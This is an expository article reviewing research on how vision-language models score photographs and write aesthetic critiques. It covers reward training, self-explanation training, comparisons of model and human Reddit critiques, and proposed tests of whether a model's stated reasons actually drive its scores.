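The concept score has one advantage over a written critique, which is that it is calculated from the reasons given for it. If the value for colour harmony falls by 0.5, the predicted score must fall by 0.05. But a concept's name may be wrong. If photographs that follow the rule of thirds also tend to have plain backgrounds, the direction called "rule of thirds" may partly measure plainness. The features used in the correction have no names. For one photograph with an actual score of 0.800, concepts alone predicted 0.673 and the combined model predicted 0.792, so unnamed features supplied most of the improvement.

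#### Reasons before the score

*Unlocking the Essence of Beauty* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Aes-R1, a model that writes a critique of a picture before scoring it. Aes-R1 learned to do this from critiques written by a commercial model. The researchers gave the commercial model people's rating of each picture (bad, fair or good) and required its analysis to match. They removed critiques that gave away the score, contradicted it or made factual errors.

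After this warm-up, Aes-R1 practised on 15,000 pictures by reinforcement learning, which means that it produced several answers for each picture and training made the better-rewarded ones more probable. One part of the reward depends on how far the predicted score p is from the average human score s:

exp(−½ × (|p − s| / σ)²),

plus a tiny constant. The researchers choose σ, which sets how quickly the reward shrinks. If σ is 0.1 and people gave the sunset 0.7, a prediction of 0.6 earns about 0.61 and a prediction of 0.5 about 0.14. The other part of the reward is higher when the model ranks the picture correctly against others in the batch. Neither part depends on whether the critique is true.

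The correlations between predicted and actual scores show what each stage contributes. The model did not train on PARA or AADB, so both are out-of-distribution.

| Training | Average of five collections | AVA | PARA | AADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.597 | 0.448 |
| Critiques with scores | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.556 | 0.357 |
| Rewards | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.819 | 0.543 |
| Critiques with scores, then rewards | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.784 | 0.539 |

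Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewards. Training on critiques before using rewards improved results on AVA but made them slightly worse on both unfamiliar collections, and added only 0.004 on average. Liu and colleagues say that the model trained on rewards alone wrote superficial, generic critiques. If so, it scored pictures about as well as Aes-R1 without giving good reasons for its scores.

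That model still had to write something before each score, so it isn't a true score-only baseline. The researchers retrained Q-Align, which only scores, on the same 15,000 pictures, and it averaged 0.512. But Q-Align also learned by a different method and without these rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what the written reasons contributed.

#### Reasons after the score

Tanji and Yamasaki (2025), in *Iterative Self-Improvement of Vision Language Models for Image Scoring and Self-Explanation*, trained a model on explanations it wrote itself. They asked it to score a picture and then explain the score, but filled in the score themselves. The model justified the score it was given, whether correct or incorrect. They then trained the model to make the answer with the correct score more probable and the answer with the incorrect score less probable.

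This teaches the model to score, but its explanation might still not match the score. So the researchers made a second set of pairs with the correct score on both answers, leaving only the explanations different. The explanation written for the wrong score usually fitted the correct one badly. They trained one copy of the model on each set, merged the two copies, and repeated the process with explanations from the merged model.

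GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how well each explanation agreed with its score. These are the results on AVA:

| Training | Rank correlation with people's scores | Agreement between score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 3.36 |
| Imitating correct scores only | 0.768 | 0.68 |
| Imitating correct scores and explanations | 0.702 | 3.13 |
| Full method, after four rounds | 0.739 | 3.57 |

The second and third rows come closest to the comparison we want, and there, training on explanations as well as scores made the scores less accurate. This is possibly because an explanation contains many tokens and a score only one, so training mostly reduces errors in wording. But when trained on scores alone, the model could no longer write a meaningful explanation.

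High agreement doesn't mean that the explanation led to the score, because the model produces the score first. One test photograph, of a bowl of soup, had the lowest possible score. Before training, the model's explanation listed soft light, balanced composition and a cosy atmosphere as strengths. After four rounds of training, the model gave the picture a 1, and its explanation described a simple bowl of soup without "any artistic or creative elements". The second verdict is closer to people's, but either explanation would fit almost any photograph of soup.

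None of these three methods trained on human-written critiques, and none had explanations based on a known rule like those Lampinen and colleagues' agents had.

### Nine models and 1,227 photographs

*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compares models' critiques directly with people's. The researchers selected posts from the Reddit collection that had a picture, at least ten words of title and description, and at least three direct replies of five words or more. They did not count duplicates, moderators' notices or comments by the person who posted the picture. This left 1,227 posts, and they used the three highest-voted critiques of each.

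They tested eight models whose weights are public, with 7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the main condition, they gave each model the photograph, its title and its description, and asked it to respond as an experienced photographer in 50 to 150 words. Each model wrote three critiques of every picture. People's critiques averaged 54 words, and the models' averages ranged from 101 to 151.

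To measure similarity, the researchers turned each critique into an embedding and calculated cosine similarity. For each of the model's three critiques, they found the closest human one and averaged the results:

⅓ × Σ max s(mᵢ, hⱼ),

where s(mᵢ, hⱼ) is the similarity between the model's critique i and the human critique j, the maximum is over j, and the sum is over i. By this measure, the models scored between 0.594 and 0.649. When the researchers compared each human critique with the other two for the same photograph, the average was only 0.514.

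The models' critiques resembled human critiques more than the human critiques resembled each other. This is partly because a model's critique had three human ones to match and a human critique had only two, but the models still scored higher when the researchers corrected for that. The models' critiques may also cover more. If one person writes only about the dark boat in the sunset and another only about the crooked horizon, their critiques have little in common, but a model's critique that mentions the boat, the horizon, the light and the mood will resemble both.

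Other measures gave the opposite result. On ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, people scored 0.147 with each other and no model did better. ROUGE-L also depends heavily on length. Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's models, scored 0.101 with no length limit and 0.163 when asked for 30 to 60 words about the same photographs.

#### The wrong picture and no picture

The researchers ran two controls on 500 posts to find out how much of the similarity came from the photograph. In one, they gave the model the correct title and description with a picture from another post. In the other, they gave it only the text. They compared both sets of results with what people had written about the real picture.

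| Model | Right picture | Wrong picture | No picture | Gain over no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.598 | 0.513 | 0.603 | −0.005 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.643 | 0.531 | 0.598 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.541 | 0.579 | 0.072 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.527 | 0.541 | 0.094 |

Across all the models and the three prompts in this test, the right picture raised the score by about 0.10 compared with the wrong one, but by only 0.03 compared with no picture.

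The text of a post can reveal a lot about its photograph. If someone writes, "Evening on the beach. Is the horizon too low?", a model can discuss horizons, warm light and empty sand without seeing the photograph. If it receives a picture of soup instead, it may write about soup, which nobody commenting on the beach photograph would mention. That could explain why the wrong picture was worse than no picture for every model and prompt. This result also means that the models use the picture they receive, since a picture they ignored couldn't have made their critiques worse.

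The small gain from including the picture is harder to interpret, because nobody ran the same control on people. A photographer who had only the title and description could also make sensible guesses, which might be nearly as similar to the top three critiques as her comments after seeing the picture. Without that comparison, we don't know how large a gain to expect from a critic who looks carefully.

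The gain tended to be larger in stronger models. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 had the largest gain, but it declined to write a critique without the picture for 11% of the posts. If the researchers counted those refusals as critiques, the refusals would have lowered its score without the picture and made the gain look bigger. GPT-5.5 had the second-largest gain, and refusals can't explain much of it because every model except Kimi-K2.6 declined at most 1.2% of the time.

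#### What the critiques cover

Ghiasvand and colleagues used lists of keywords to record which of seven aspects each critique mentioned. These are the percentages in the main condition:

| Aspect | People | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 48.2 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| Subject | 35.8 | 74.2 | 81.6 |
| Technique | 33.7 | 54.4 | 62.9 |
| Lighting | 23.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Colour | 22.1 | 65.9 | 69.1 |
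| Exposure | 11.0 | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| Mood | 10.5 | 61.3 | 64.4 |

All nine models mentioned composition in more than 97% of their critiques, even though the prompt named no aspects. The seven models that also wrote critiques of 30 to 60 words still mentioned it in more than 91% of those, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

Counting keywords exaggerates the gap between models and people because it misses some of the advice people give. One person told a photographer that a butterfly was "a bit tight on the left side" and suggested moving the camera, which is advice about composition but contains none of the keywords. When GPT-4o labelled a sample of critiques, it found composition in 69% of the critiques people wrote and mood in 49%. By either method, the models covered most aspects more often than people did.

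The models also repeated themselves. In the main condition, three critiques of one photograph by the same model had an average similarity of at least 0.797, while critiques by three different people averaged 0.436. The comparison is uneven, though, because one person critiquing the same photograph three times would probably repeat herself too.

#### Better, but different?

The researchers then asked four language models to judge which of two critiques would be more useful to the photographer. The judges received the photograph with one critique by a person and one by a model, in random order and without names. On average, they chose GPT-5.5's critique over the person's 94% of the time and Kimi-K2.6's 92% of the time. With a limit of 30 to 60 words, the figures fell to 86% and 79%, so length seems to explain only part of the preference.

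For the two smallest models in this test, the result depended on the judge. GPT-4o chose their critiques over people's 73% and 81% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 chose them 11% and 9% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of what photographers would find useful, because no people judged usefulness and GPT-5.5 helped judge its own critiques, which it chose 99% of the time. However, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also chose GPT-5.5's critiques much more often than people's.

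The same judges rated how similar the two critiques were in substance, on a scale where 1 meant completely different, 2 mostly different and 3 half similar. GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 2.65. Two people rated 150 pairs from three other models, averaging 2.59. They gave the same rating to only 32% of pairs, but were within one point of each other on 74%.

This test doesn't show that models notice different things from people, because every pair compared a model with a person. Two people's critiques of one photograph might also be mostly different, and the embeddings suggest that they often are. To show a difference, the judges would also have to rate pairs of critiques by two people.

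### A manner or an eye?

These results have two plausible explanations. Models may have learned how critiques are usually written, so that after training on thousands of comments that discuss composition, then light, then mood, they produce something similar for any picture. Or the stronger models may use the picture but mention different things, or more things.

The first reading fits the small models well. The person who posted the butterfly picture set aside its poor focus and asked about the composition, but the smaller models still discussed the focus. In another case, people told a photographer that too little of a product was sharp, while a small model called the same blur pleasing. A critic who had learned only that blurred backgrounds often earn praise would make this mistake.

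It fits the strongest models less well. They answered the question about composition and gave much the same advice as people, such as cropping out empty space. People split two to one on whether another scene was too dark, and the two strong models in that example also disagreed, though they recommended the same remedy. These are a few selected examples, but together with the larger gains from the right picture, they suggest that the strongest models find some of the same faults as people. These models still cover most of the usual aspects whatever the question, so they seem to have a set manner of critique as well as something to say about the picture.

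Similarity to human critiques can't show how much a model has learned from written critiques and how much it uses the picture. If a model's critique correctly mentions that a boat's reflection is missing, it may be less similar to the human ones because it includes a detail that people missed. Inventing a "leading line" may make it more similar, since so many people write about leading lines. People's reasons can also be wrong, so a perfect imitation would include their mistakes.

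Hu and colleagues found that a model can write the expected sort of critique and still judge poorly. Besides collecting critiques, they built a test of 301 cases in which a model decides whether an image suits a particular use. In one example, a model approves a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its silhouette and material. ArtQuant-APDD, a model that specialises in aesthetics, shared more wording with the reference critiques than GPT-5.2 did, but it got only 29.6% of the cases right, while GPT-5.2 got 71.4% and Claude Opus 5 got 91.7%.

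The four specialists in this test answered yes to between 59% and 77% of the yes-or-no questions, although yes was the right answer to only 38%. They are good at finding something to praise, but that doesn't help them recognize when an attractive dress is unsuitable for a funeral. However, the test requires a lot of cultural knowledge, and the specialists may have less of it than the leading general models.

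### Testing whether the reason matters

Suppose a model gives the sunset 7.8 and says that the dark boat makes it work. Removing the boat and asking for a new score would test that reason, but any editing may leave traces that lower the score. As a control, researchers could take another copy and remove a rock of about the same size that the critique did not mention. Let S be the original score. The boat's effect beyond that of the editing is

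(S − S without boat) − (S − S without rock) = S without rock − S without boat.

If the score falls to 7.0 without the boat and 7.6 without the rock, the boat mattered 0.6 points more than the rock. If it falls to 7.0 in both cases, the boat mattered no more to the score than the rock, even though the critique mentions only the boat. One picture would prove little, but the average over several hundred would show whether a model's critiques tend to identify what its scores depend on.

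New voters should also score the edited pictures, because a critique can accurately explain the model's score without explaining people's scores. For example, a model that overvalues contrast might produce a critique that attributes a picture's high score to its contrast. If lowering the contrast reduced the model's score but not people's scores, the critique would be right about the model, but the model wouldn't have learned people's taste.

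Critiques that give advice allow a simpler test. If a model generates advice to improve a photograph by cropping the left side, someone can crop it and ask people which version they prefer, without showing them the critique. A model that had learned only the style of critiques would often generate advice that makes no difference or makes the picture worse. The test doesn't depend on whether the model's critique resembles anyone else's.

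If a model gives its reasons before its score, as Aes-R1 does, researchers can also change the written reason and leave the picture alone. If they replace "the boat gives the eye somewhere to rest" with "the boat is a distraction" and the score stays the same, that sentence had no influence on the score. There is some evidence that the score influences the explanation in models that give the score first. Tanji and Yamasaki supplied scores, some of them wrong, and the model's explanations tended to agree with whichever score it had received.

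#### An unfamiliar art form

A manner learned from critiques should also be less useful for pictures that few people have written about. Yao and Qiu (2025), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, gave models a psychological test of 50 pairs of abstract designs. The two designs in each pair are alike, except that the test's makers deliberately put faults in one, and the task is to choose the better design. In 1979, adults chose correctly about 70% of the time and children about 60%.

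Five small models, with about 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, took the test five times each with slightly different instructions. Of their 1,180 usable answers, 49.5% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model got 54.2%, but if all five were guessing, at least one would often score that high. Every version of the instructions also asked the models to justify their choice, so they were giving reasons for answers that, judging by the results, were little better than guesses.

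This fits the first reading, but only for small models. Yao and Qiu did not test the leading models, which did much better than small ones in the other experiments. The scores for people are also nearly fifty years old, and people today might disagree with the test's makers about which designs are faulty.

Researchers would have to vary the training to find out what a model learns from the critiques themselves. They could train three copies of the same vision-language model on the same photographs and scores. The first copy would get nothing else, the second would also learn to predict people's critiques of those photographs, and the third would learn to predict, for each photograph, a critique of a different one. The third copy would learn the style of a critique as well as the second did, but it would learn nothing from the critiques about the photographs they were paired with.

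All three copies would then score works in a form absent from their training, perhaps one artists invented for the experiment, and new people would score the same works. If the second copy's scores were closest to people's, the content of the critiques must have helped it. If the second and third copies did equally well, the model would have learned nothing useful from the critiques except perhaps how critics write.
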